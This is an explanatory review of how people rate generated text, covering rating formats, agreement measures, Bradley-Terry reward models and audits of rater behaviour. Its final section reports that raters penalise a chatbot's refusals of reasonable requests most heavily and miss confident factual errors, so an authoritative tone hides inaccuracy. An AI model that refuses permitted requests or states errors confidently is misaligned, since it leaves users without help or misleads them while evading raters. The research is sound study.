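# Coarse and Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Generated Text: What the Evidence Shows

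## Ways of asking people to judge generated text

Computer programs now write translations, summaries, medical advice and much else, and most of these tasks have no single correct answer. A question about back pain, for example, has many acceptable answers, and a program that compares each new answer word by word with a model answer will mark down many good ones. Researchers therefore ask people to read and judge the text, which they call human evaluation. Developers use the judgements to compare how well different systems write and to train systems to produce text that people approve of.

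Researchers ask raters to judge generated text in several ways. Some ask which of two texts is better. Others ask for a score, several scores on separate qualities, or answers to a checklist, and some ask raters to mark the exact words that are wrong. A single judgment of a whole text is called coarse feedback, and almost anything more detailed is called fine-grained. The difference matters most for long texts, because a long text can be good nearly throughout and still contain one sentence that makes it harmful.

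### One question, two answers

A patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has hurt their back and asks a chatbot how to treat the pain at home. Answer A is ten sentences long, friendly and well organised, with sensible advice on heat, gentle movement and the warning signs that call for a doctor. But its seventh sentence contains the dangerous claim that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, when taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding. Answer B is also ten sentences long. It is flat and a little repetitive but contains no errors.

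Here is what a careful rater might record about the pair in each format. The figures are only illustrative.

| Format | Answer A (lively, one dangerous sentence) | Answer B (dull, no errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | | Better |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 55 | 70 |
| Correctness, completeness, fluency (1 to 5 each) | 2, 5, 5 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Checklist of five yes-or-no items | 4 yes; "no" on "warns against ibuprofen and similar drugs" | 4 yes; "no" on "says how long recovery takes" |
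| Marked spans | "ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin": severe error | No marks |

This rater noticed the error, but the first row records only a vote for B. A researcher who opens the file later cannot tell why B won or by how much. The single scores show the size of the gap but not the reason for it. The three separate scores show that A's problem is factual, but they add up to 12 for both answers. The checklist also ends in a tie, because B loses as much for omitting recovery time as A loses for its ibuprofen advice. Whoever combines the detailed answers has to decide how much each one counts, or the detail is lost in the total. Only the marked span shows which words to fix, but a rater who marks only errors leaves no record of how dull B is.

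A hurried rater given the same pair might skim past the seventh sentence, pick A, and score the answers 5 and 4. From those records, we can't tell whether she missed the mistake or saw it and thought the rest of the answer made up for it. The checklist item about ibuprofen would probably have made her look again, but only because the person who wrote the checklist had foreseen that error.

### Three meanings of "fine-grained"

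The formats in the table differ in at least three ways, and people use "fine-grained" for all of them.

Ways of asking people to judge generated text differ in scale resolution, the number of dimensions and the unit of judgement. Scale resolution is the number of distinct values a rater can give. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021), a form for documenting evaluation experiments, asks researchers to report it. The number is 2 for a forced choice between two texts, 3 if the rater may also express no preference, 5 for a five-point scale and 100 for a slider with 100 recorded positions. Dimensions are the qualities a rater scores separately, such as correctness or fluency. The unit of judgement is the piece of text that a single judgement covers, which can be the whole answer, a sentence, a clause or a few words.

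Asking people to judge smaller units of text can identify the ibuprofen sentence as the problem, even if they only mark each unit right or wrong. A finer scale for the whole response can't locate the error, and a separate score for correctness shows only that the problem is factual, not which fact is wrong.

*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a study similar to the warfarin example, shows that the unit being judged and the scale can vary independently. It took 100 questions that patients had sent to a health service and paired each with three answers, one from physicians and two from language models. Six physicians rated the answers on correctness, relevance and whether they communicated risks. Sometimes they judged the whole answer, and sometimes they judged one highlighted sentence in its context. Both tasks used a five-point scale, so only the unit changed. In their analysis,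 Bologna and colleagues merged the five points into three and, in one version, reduced the sentence ratings to a pass or fail for the whole answer. A single incorrect sentence failed the answer on correctness, while a single relevant sentence was enough to pass it on relevance. The unit was therefore fine, but the final scale had only two points. Under that rule, Answer A in the warfarin example would fail on correctness because one of its ten sentences is wrong.

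Checklists are the most confusing format to classify as coarse or fine. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, sort rubrics (explicit sets of scoring criteria) into holistic ones, which yield one overall judgement, analytic ones, which score several dimensions, and atomic ones, which break quality into minimal yes-or-no statements. They place atomic rubrics, or checklists, at the fine end, which is reasonable because each item covers one narrow point. But each item allows only two answers, so by number of scale points a checklist is as coarse as a binary choice. The phrase "fine-grained versus binary" therefore conflates how much each judgement covers (its unit) with how many answers it allows (its resolution). If a checklist beats a 1-to-5 score in an experiment, that is not evidence for longer scales.

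Raters can also either compare outputs or score them one at a time. Shimorina and Belz treat this choice, relative or absolute, as a separate question and note that either mode can in principle go with any quality criterion. A rater can compare two answers on correctness alone, or compare them overall and say on a seven-step scale how much better the winner is. The familiar binary preference is relative, has two values, treats quality as a single notion and applies to the whole text. When a study finds that such preferences miss something, any of these four properties could be the cause.

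Allowing ties also affects the results. In *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024), medical annotators compared pairs of long answers on several criteria and often disagreed. In the most common kind of disagreement, one annotator picked a winner and the other chose a tie or neither. Forcing them to pick a winner would have hidden that uncertainty by recording it as a preference.

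### How researchers have usually asked

For years, people were usually asked to judge generated text on a short numbered scale, commonly called a Likert scale. In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) counted 14 uses of a five-point scale and 10 of preference judgements in papers from two 2018 conferences; all other methods were much less common. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation*, reviewed 135 papers from the previous ten years and found rating or Likert scales in 63% of them. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, cite a larger 2021 count by van der Lee's team, in which the share was 56% (82 of 147 studies).

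More recent figures look lower, mainly because they come from keyword searches, which miss papers that describe their method in unexpected words. *Never Truly Out of Fashion* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek, 2026) searched 24,291 papers. Among those with a human evaluation, it detected Likert ratings in 13.8% of the papers from 2015 and 28.7% of those from 2025. The marking of error spans rose from 3.7% to 8.0% over the same decade. These numbers are lower bounds, so the direction is more informative than the level. In evaluations meant to catch errors, span marking is nearly as common as Likert scales. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) examined 64 human evaluations of hallucination (content without support in the source or in fact) from 2019 to 2024. Raters assigned categories in 28 of them, used Likert scales in 14, marked spans in 12 and made pairwise comparisons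 in only 5.

Most of these are not true Likert scales, which, as Amidei and colleagues explain, add up a person's answers to several agree-or-disagree statements about the same thing. Only one paper in their collection used a Likert scale that way. Averaging single ratings assumes that going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 4 to 5. Of the 85 papers with such scales, 68 made this assumption and only 3 gave a reason. With averaging, a system rated 5, 5, 5 and 1 gets the same score as one rated 4 every time, even if the 1 was for an answer that could put a patient in hospital.

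One problem with rating text on separate dimensions is that papers name them inconsistently. Gehrmann and colleagues report a survey by Howcroft's team that found 204 named qualities across 165 papers. The team could reduce these to 71 distinct criteria, 15 of which had been called "fluency". Careful definitions help. In a 2021 exercise with a detailed protocol for checking accuracy, raters agreed well, but each 300-word text took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30.

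### Reliability and validity

A format for rating text is reliable if independent raters give the same judgement, and valid if that judgement reflects what matters. For the back-pain patient, what matters most is not bleeding.

Raters can agree completely and still be wrong. Three hurried raters might all prefer Answer A, for example, which would be a dangerous verdict. This can also happen when raters judge individual sentences. Bologna and colleagues had physicians rate six randomly chosen sentences per answer, which covered all or nearly all of most answers in their data. But in a ten-sentence answer like A, six random sentences would leave out the seventh 40% of the time, and the physicians could then agree on every sentence they saw and pass the answer.

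*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) states that agreement is necessary for good labels but not sufficient. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, points out that oversimplified guidelines can raise agreement. Low agreement, in turn, may reflect real ambiguity in the text, so even the claim that agreement is necessary needs some qualification. Two doctors who disagree about whether A or B is "better overall" may agree entirely about the ibuprofen and differ on how much a friendly tone matters. Researchers report reliability far more readily than validity because reliability takes only a second rater, whereas validity requires an outside standard for the right judgement.

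### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of cases in which raters agree. Its weakness is that raters who mostly give the same label will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Take two doctors who each label the same 100 answers as safe or unsafe.

| | Doctor 2: safe | Doctor 2: unsafe |
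|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1: safe | 84 | 6 |
| Doctor 1: unsafe | 6 | 4 |

The two doctors agree on 88 of the 100 answers, so observed agreement is 0.88. Each doctor says "safe" 90% of the time. If they labelled at random at those rates, both would say "safe" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would say "unsafe" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so expected chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18, or about 0.33. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the common convention that kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and above 0.8 is strong, so 0.33 is poor even though the doctors agree on 88% of the answers.

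Kappa drops when one label dominates, even if raw agreement stays the same. If each doctor had called half the answers unsafe, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes this pattern among physicians, whose raw agreement was high but whose chance-corrected agreement was lower for models that got most answers wrong. Some researchers prefer Randolph's kappa, a variant that treats every label as equally likely by chance and gives 0.76 for the table above. The low original kappa is still informative. When dangerous errors are rare, most of the agreement is on answers that no one flagged, and here the two doctors agreed on only 4 of the 16 answers that at least one of them called unsafe.

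Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to larger groups of raters, using the share of rater pairs who agree on each item. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle missing ratings, and it suits rating scales because it can treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

For 0-to-100 scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the texts rather than from differences between raters or noise. One version applies to a single rater's scores and another to the average of several raters' scores. The version for averages gives higher values because individual quirks partly cancel out, so readers need to know which one a paper reports. Rank correlation (Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau) measures only how closely two sets of scores agree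 on the order of the texts, from 1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order. If one rater always scores ten points below another, their rank correlation is 1 even though they never give the same score.

Marked spans need another measure, and *Text Annotation Handbook* (2023) describes the usual one, F1. It treats one rater's marks as correct and the other's as predictions, then takes the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted marks that are correct) and recall (the share of correct marks that were predicted). If the rater treated as correct marks four spans, the other marks five, and three match, precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.67. F1 does not correct for chance agreement. In the strict version, two raters get no credit for catching the same error if one marks "ibuprofen is safe" and the other marks the whole sentence. James warns that scores from different measures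 are not always comparable, so an F1 of 0.5 for spans and a kappa of 0.6 for whole answers do not show that whole answers are easier to agree on.

Van der Lee and colleagues found that only 12.5% of the human evaluations in papers from 2018 included an agreement statistic, and most of the reported values were between 0.3 and 0.5.

### What the judgements are for

To rank systems, researchers collect judgements on many outputs from each system and compare the averages or win rates. A coarse format may be good enough for this, because they only need to know which system is better. Gehrmann and colleagues distinguish between selecting the best model and characterising how good that model is. A hundred binary choices may be enough to select the best model but still leave a developer with no idea what to repair.

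The other use is training, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a language model that can already write passable answers. They have it write two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. They use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. (The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other.) The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Raters never see most of the answers that shape the final system, because the reward model scores them instead.

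The reward model normally returns a single number for a whole answer, and Chen and colleagues argue that such numbers are too coarse to capture judgements with many aspects. In the warfarin example, a rater who prefers Answer A gives one verdict on ten sentences. That verdict doesn't distinguish the sentence about ibuprofen from the nine good ones, so training can push the model towards all ten. Other comparisons may correct this if enough raters notice similar errors and choose the other answer.

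## What theory says a single choice or score leaves out

A single choice or score for a long answer loses detail, and more can be lost when developers pool thousands of these judgments to decide which system is better. An average rating or a count of wins identifies the better system only under certain conditions, most of which economists worked out long before chatbots existed.

### A system as a lottery

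*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) treats a text generator as what economists call a lottery, a set of possible outcomes that each have a probability. A chatbot, for example, can answer the same question in many ways, some more likely than others. The utility of an outcome here means how good the rater finds the text. A rater who gives an answer 4 out of 5 is estimating its utility. Averaging these ratings gives an estimate of the lottery's expected utility, which is the average utility of the texts it produces.

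That average only makes sense if utility is cardinal, meaning that equal steps on the scale are worth equal amounts. If utility is ordinal, only the order of the scores is meaningful.

The rater's preferences must also follow expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that people choose as if maximising expected utility when their preferences satisfy four axioms. The person must be able to rank any two lotteries or call them equal (completeness), and anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z must prefer X to Z (transitivity). If Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z must be exactly as good as Y (continuity). Mixing the same third lottery into both X and Y must not change which one the person prefers (independence).

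Independence can easily fail for text generators. A hospital might prefer a lively chatbot to a dull one when both are safe. If one in a hundred answers from each were dangerous, the hospital might reject both and no longer care which was livelier, but the lively one would still have the higher average rating. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of offensive language, which can make a commercial system unusable however good the rest of its output is. Counting wins has the same weakness, because a system can win more than half its comparisons and still be the worse choice if it sometimes fails badly.

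### When rounding reverses a preference

Even if the axioms hold and the rater sees every step on the scale as equal, a Likert scale can still put two systems in the wrong order because the rater has to round.

Suppose a rater privately values texts anywhere from 0 to 5 but rounds each value up to a whole number when reporting it. System X always produces texts the rater values at 2.9 and scores as 3. System Y produces texts the rater values at 2.1 half the time and 3.1 the other half, and scores as 3 and 4. X is better on average (2.9 against 2.6) but has a lower average rating (3 against 3.5), because rounding adds 0.1 to the value of each of X's texts and 0.9 to each of Y's. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that, in general, the order flips whenever the true gap between the systems (here 0.3) is smaller than the extra amount that rounding adds to the worse one (here 0.8).

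Rounding to the nearest whole number would fix this example, but the same problem would arise in others. If X always produced texts worth 2.4, and Y produced texts worth 1.6 and 2.6 equally often, X would again be better by 0.3 on average, but its average rounded score would be 2 and Y's would be 2.5.

These examples don't establish how often such reversals happen in practice. Rounding up never adds more than one point, so it can't reverse a gap of more than a point, but many new systems improve on their rivals by less than that. The examples also depend on utilities that bunch together just above or just below a cut-off. If both systems' texts are spread evenly between the scale points, rounding up adds about half a point to each and the errors cancel. A finer scale also reduces the problem. With 100 steps over the same range, rounding can't reverse a gap larger than 0.05. This favors a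 slider if raters can use the extra positions consistently, which only experiments can settle.

### Raters who use the scale differently

Scores from several raters are also hard to combine, because people use the same scale differently. Suppose two people score the same two systems from 0 to 100. Ana keeps to the bottom of the scale and gives X 8 and Y 2. Ben uses the middle and gives X 40 and Y 60. The averages are 24 for X and 31 for Y, so Ben's preference decides the result. Ben may care more about the difference than Ana does, or he may just spread his numbers out more, and a researcher can't tell which from the scores.

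Researchers often respond by standardising, or rescaling each person's scores to the same average and spread. This removes Ben's advantage, but also any real difference in how much the two of them care. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky add that it may not work when the scores don't follow a normal distribution. They draw on a 2003 proof by Craig Boutilier that averaging across people is sound if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible outcomes and gives those two the same values. In translation, researchers can come close to meeting this condition by showing every rater a correct and an incorrect version of the sentence. But there is no single best response to show them for the back-pain question, for stories or for most chatbot conversations.

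### Asking about systems instead of texts

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose a method, system-level probabilistic assessment, that avoids averaging scores across texts. A rater reads several texts from two systems and then estimates the chance, from 0 to 100%, that one system writes better than the other. The rater decides how heavily a bad failure should count against several small successes. Percentages are also easier to average across people than scores, because 50% means "no idea which is better" for everyone.

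Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested this on short stories by human writers and by four versions of the language model GPT-3, named ada, babbage, curie and davinci from smallest to largest. They recruited 100 crowdworkers and kept the responses of 90. Each worker read five stories from each of the five sources, without knowing which source was human. Based on earlier research, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected each larger model to beat the next smaller one, and the human writers to beat ada and tie with davinci.

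| Comparison | Expected result | Average estimated chance that the first is better | Average difference in 1-to-5 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage and ada | Babbage better | 68.8% | +0.64 |
| Curie and babbage | Curie better | 63.0% | +0.32 (not significant) |
| Davinci and curie | Davinci better | 57.5% | +0.24 (not significant) |
| Human and ada | Human better | 58.0% | +0.82 |
| Human and davinci | No difference | 54.4% (not significant) | −0.39 |

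The probability estimates matched all five expectations and the Likert ratings matched two, but the comparison was uneven. Workers gave a Likert rating only to the first story by each writer, whereas their probability estimates drew on all five stories. Two of the three Likert failures were differences in the expected direction that were too small to reach significance, which could be the result of reading fewer stories. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that a shortage of data doesn't explain these failures, because they calculate almost perfect statistical power for every test. But they base this on the differences they observed, and a test that misses significance can't have near-perfect power to detect a difference of the size it observed.

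The method also makes two changes at once. Workers compare instead of scoring, and they judge systems instead of individual texts, so the experiment supports the combination but doesn't show which change helped. Workers answer with the probability that one system is better, so a worker who thinks X is only slightly better can still answer 95%. In a follow-up with generated images, people who had seen only one image from each system were surprisingly confident, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend showing at least four.

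### How Bradley-Terry gets strength from choices

The Bradley-Terry model, which developers use to train reward models on choices, gives each text a strength, r, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two texts of equal strength each win half the time. A gap of 1 means the stronger text wins 73% of the time, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 3 means 95%. Developers can also use the formula to estimate the gap from comparison results, by taking the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses. If A wins 75 comparisons out of 100, the estimated gap is ln(75/25), or 1.1. If A wins 99, it is 4.6.

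Many choices between pairs of texts together yield scores that rank the texts and show how far apart they are. The model assumes that people make errors when they judge, and that these errors reverse close comparisons more often than lopsided ones. It therefore estimates how much better one text is than another from how consistently people choose it.

How consistently people prefer one answer to another doesn't show how much the difference matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes two pairs of answers. In one pair, the answers are identical except that one has an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one answer has accurate health information and the other has dangerous advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better answer both times, so Bradley-Terry would assign both pairs about the same gap. The paper also points out that most preference datasets contain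 only one comparison for each pair, which isn't enough to estimate a win rate.

A reward model can partly make up for this by learning from similar pairs, but that usually means pooling choices from different people. Suppose 70% of users favour A by a gap of 1.5 and 30% favour B by a gap of 5. The larger group picks A 82% of the time and the smaller group almost never does, so A wins 57% of all comparisons. But averaged over all users, B is ahead by 0.45. The minority's stronger preference adds little to B's share of comparisons because a choice probability can't go above 100%.

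Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that when each user supplies a single comparison, some loss of average utility is unavoidable in some cases, even with unlimited users. They measure this loss as distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a training method delivers. In the worst case, standard RLHF has far higher distortion than the unavoidable minimum.

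In theory, asking the same people again would help. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows that a few repeated comparisons by the same user on the same task can be enough to recover the ranking by average utility. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two systems. But the proof treats each repeat as a fresh random draw, and a person who sees the same two answers five times will probably remember which one they chose. If they make the same choice every time, the repeats add no information. Developers also rarely have repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that a January 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average.

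### One large gain against two small ones

Choices between pairs of answers can favor the model that is worse overall, even when one person makes all the choices and never errs. Whitfill and Slocum imagine two models that answer three prompts. Model A avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B is better by 0.2 on each of the other two. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better overall by 99.6.

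They prove that no training method that uses only such comparisons can always select the best available model. The proof considers two models that differ on two prompts, with the first model better on one and the second better on the other. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data will be identical, however much they collect, so any method must select the same model for both developers, and that model will be the wrong one for one of them.

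The proof is correct, but it is about worst cases, so the word "always" is essential to its claim. If one model is better on every prompt, there is nothing to trade off. Trade-offs do occur in practice. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through an ordinary training run, 27% ended up with a higher loss than they started with, though this doesn't tell us whether those were the right examples to sacrifice.

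The theorem also applies only to comparisons made one prompt at a time. If a rater saw all three answers from each model together and chose the better set, that choice would reflect the medical error, even without a score. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's method is close to this. But nobody can read and weigh thousands of answers at once, and Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a person might need weeks to decide between two commercial chatbots.

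### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum instead showed labellers a prompt with two answers and asked which was better and the most they would pay to get it rather than the other. Economists use these willingness-to-pay questions to value things that have no market price. Money suits the purpose because $5 is worth five times $1, whereas nobody knows whether a 5 on a Likert scale is worth five times a 1.

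Five labellers produced more than 25,000 of these judgements. In one high-priced pair, a person asked about common data structures, and the worse answer was a spreadsheet error message. In a low-priced pair, both answers explained "nuclear family" accurately, and one was a little more formal. The labellers informally reported that naming a price took only 6 to 10% longer than just choosing, probably because they had already read both answers.

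To check that the prices weren't just noise, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the prices and another on the choices alone, then used both to predict unseen prices. The model trained on prices had 56% lower squared error. This shows that the prices follow a pattern that a model can learn, and that Bradley-Terry doesn't recover the same pattern from choices. But the target was willingness to pay, which clearly favored the model trained on prices, and the result is not evidence that the prices reflect what really matters.

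There are reasons to doubt that they do. The labellers didn't pay anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite a review that found stated and real payments fairly similar, but these labellers were pricing answers to other people's questions, so someone who doesn't take warfarin might offer very little to remove the sentence about ibuprofen. The labellers also agreed with one another only about 67% of the time on a small shared set, and only one labeller priced each training example.

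The training experiments are a better test because some used other targets. Whitfill and Slocum compared direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model, with a version that uses the prices.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Selected the model that the labeller preferred overall (three prompts) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
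| Favoured the preferred answer in new pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by a language model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first row is the most persuasive because its target was a real preference between models. Labellers judged individual answers, then said which of two models they preferred across all three prompts. In the 48 cases out of 401 where the two methods disagreed, prices led to the right model 92% of the time and choices 33%. However, Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so the figures may be too favourable. Choices alone selected the right model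 in 83% of cases, so the failure the theorem describes was possible but not typical.

The remaining rows are weaker evidence because most of the percentages are close to 50% and depend heavily on one training setting, which controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. When the model could drift further, the version trained on prices favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time, compared with 50% for the version trained on choices. When the model had to stay closer, both versions favoured it only 34% of the time. Across the rows, training on prices helped where the difference was important and hurt where it was only style, which fits the theory.

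In another experiment, Whitfill and Slocum replaced the labellers with an existing reward model that supplied the exact gaps in reward between responses. Training on these gaps gave 50% higher average reward than training on choices. People can't report the strength of their preferences perfectly, so the result shows how much that information could help under ideal conditions.

Some developers already collect more detail than a single choice by asking whether an answer is slightly better or much better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) argues that the usual ways of using these labels, such as adding a fixed margin for "much better", are guesswork with no model of how people assign the labels. It proposes ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, and reports consistent improvements across benchmarks.

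Prices and graded choices make the scale finer, but they still apply to the whole answer. A developer who wants to correct one sentence therefore needs rewards attached to parts of the text.

### When comparing beats scoring

The argument against collecting only choices depends on people being able to report how strongly they prefer one text to another about as accurately as they can choose between them, and often they can't.

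Comparisons that a researcher derives from scores can contain more errors than comparisons people make directly. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) explains that this is because people don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting. Scores are therefore not always at least as good as direct comparisons, even though anyone who has two scores can work out which is higher.

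They tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 workers to either compare or score. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives revised figures. Errors here are wrong orderings, but the last two tasks had no correct answers, so their figures show how often workers disagreed.

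| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
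| Relevance of image search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster in all seven tasks and more accurate, or more consistent, in six. Each comparison still yields only a yes or a no, so a researcher has to ask whether lower noise makes up for the lost detail. Shah and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about noise, the error in the final estimates shrinks at the same rate for both methods. With d items and n judgements, it is proportional to d/n either way. Collecting more data therefore doesn't change which method is better. Comparing wins if

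b × (noise variance when comparing) < (noise variance when scoring)

where b depends on the noise and on how widely the items' true qualities vary. The proof only places b within a wide range, so it gives no exact cut-off. The practical advice from Shah and colleagues is to try both methods on a few items with known answers and measure the noise.

When the judgements of five workers were combined, the results mostly followed the theory. For city distances, comparisons gave about half the squared error of scores (0.168 against 0.330). For spelling mistakes, where the two kinds of judgement had been almost equally noisy, scores gave a very slightly lower error (0.350 against 0.358), but comparisons still gave the better rank order.

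The spelling and tagline tasks are the most relevant to long texts, and comparing helped accuracy least in those two. Neither task is much like judging a page of medical advice, so the case for comparing long texts rests more on speed than on accuracy. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers may have had some of the advantages of both comparing and scoring, since they saw two answers side by side and put a price on the difference.

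### What badly calibrated scores are still worth

*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) shows that scores can contain useful information beyond their order, even when people use scales very differently. The other common argument for comparisons, that these differences mean only the order can be trusted, is therefore too strong.

In the simplest case, each of two reviewers scores a different item, assigned at random. One reviewer may be harsh and the other generous, or their scales may be distorted in any other way, as long as each would give a better item a higher score. Neither reviewer has seen both items, so a method based on rankings can only guess. Always picking the item with the higher score may do no better. If the generous reviewer's lowest score is above the harsh one's highest, that rule always picks the item the generous reviewer scored.

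Wang and Shah found a rule that beats guessing whatever the distortion. It usually picks the item with the higher score but sometimes picks the other one, and the larger the gap between the scores, the more likely it is to pick the higher. One version picks the higher score with probability

½ × (1 + gap / (1 + gap))

Suppose the items are really worth 0.8 and 0.4, and the generous reviewer adds 1 to every score. If the generous reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.4, and with a gap of 1.4 the rule is right 79% of the time. If the harsh reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 0.8 and 1.4, so the worse item has the higher score. But the gap is only 0.6, so the rule picks the higher score less often, 69% of the time, and is right the other 31%. Averaged over both cases, the rule is right 55% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It does better than guessing because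 the gap tends to be wider when the generous reviewer has the better item.

No rule without a random element can guarantee beating guessing in every such case, and averages and medians can fail however many reviewers take part. The random rule has this guarantee, but it can be less accurate than a simpler rule. In a simulation with two perfectly calibrated reviewers, it made only about 25% fewer errors than guessing, while trusting the higher score would have made none. With one biased reviewer, it made about 9% fewer errors than guessing. Few developers would choose between medical chatbots this way, but the result matters because it refutes the claim that badly calibrated scores contain nothing beyond their order.

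Wang and Shah have careful work such as peer review in mind. They warn that on quick paid tasks, like the seven on Mechanical Turk, people's scores may not match their own rankings. Physicians who assess long medical answers are probably closer to peer reviewers. Their scores can be harsh, generous or unevenly spaced and still be useful, as long as each physician gives better answers higher scores, apart from some random noise. A rater who regularly skims past errors like the one about ibuprofen doesn't meet that condition, and asking her to compare the answers instead wouldn't help.

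## What overall verdicts reward in audits and deployed chatbots

Researchers can find out what raters respond to by measuring properties of the rated texts, such as errors, length or tone, and checking which ones best predict the overall verdicts. Training on those verdicts is likely to produce more of the properties that best predict them, whether or not the raters meant to reward them.

### Which errors lower a score

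In an early audit of this kind, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers check 900 texts for ten kinds of error and mark each error as present or absent. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four language models and from human writers. A text could be harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, off topic, badly formatted, factually wrong, unfaithful to the request or self-contradictory. It could also refuse a reasonable request or go beyond what a chatbot can do, for example by offering to make a phone call. A different group of crowdworkers rated the same texts from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important.

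The researchers then fitted a Lasso regression, which predicts the overall score by subtracting a fixed amount for each kind of error and leaves out errors that add little to the prediction. Refusing a request lowered the score most. Factual errors and unfaithfulness to the request lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no effect, but they were the rarest, each appearing in fewer than 1% of answers, so the result doesn't mean that people tolerate harmful text.

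Raters may have noticed the factual errors and not minded them much, or they may have missed them. The error marks were also less reliable for facts, which would weaken any statistical link with the scores. Factual errors are harder to spot than refusals because finding one may take a search. Crowdworkers' agreement on Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors.

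Attention seems to be part of the explanation. The crowdworkers who checked for errors also gave each answer an overall score at the end, and in almost every case their scores followed the errors more closely than those of people who hadn't checked. But they may also have wanted their scores to look consistent with the errors they had just marked.

### Confident errors

The crowdworkers' error marks also had problems. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or unsure, or to use simple or complex language. A different tone might affect how many errors the models really made, so the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

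| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

In the first three rows, the crowdworkers' error counts rank the three tones in the reverse order of the researchers' counts. The crowdworkers marked more than half as many errors as the researchers in the unsure answers, about a fifth as many in the default ones and less than a tenth as many in the authoritative ones. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers' marks would have picked the authoritative tone as the most accurate, when it was actually the least accurate.

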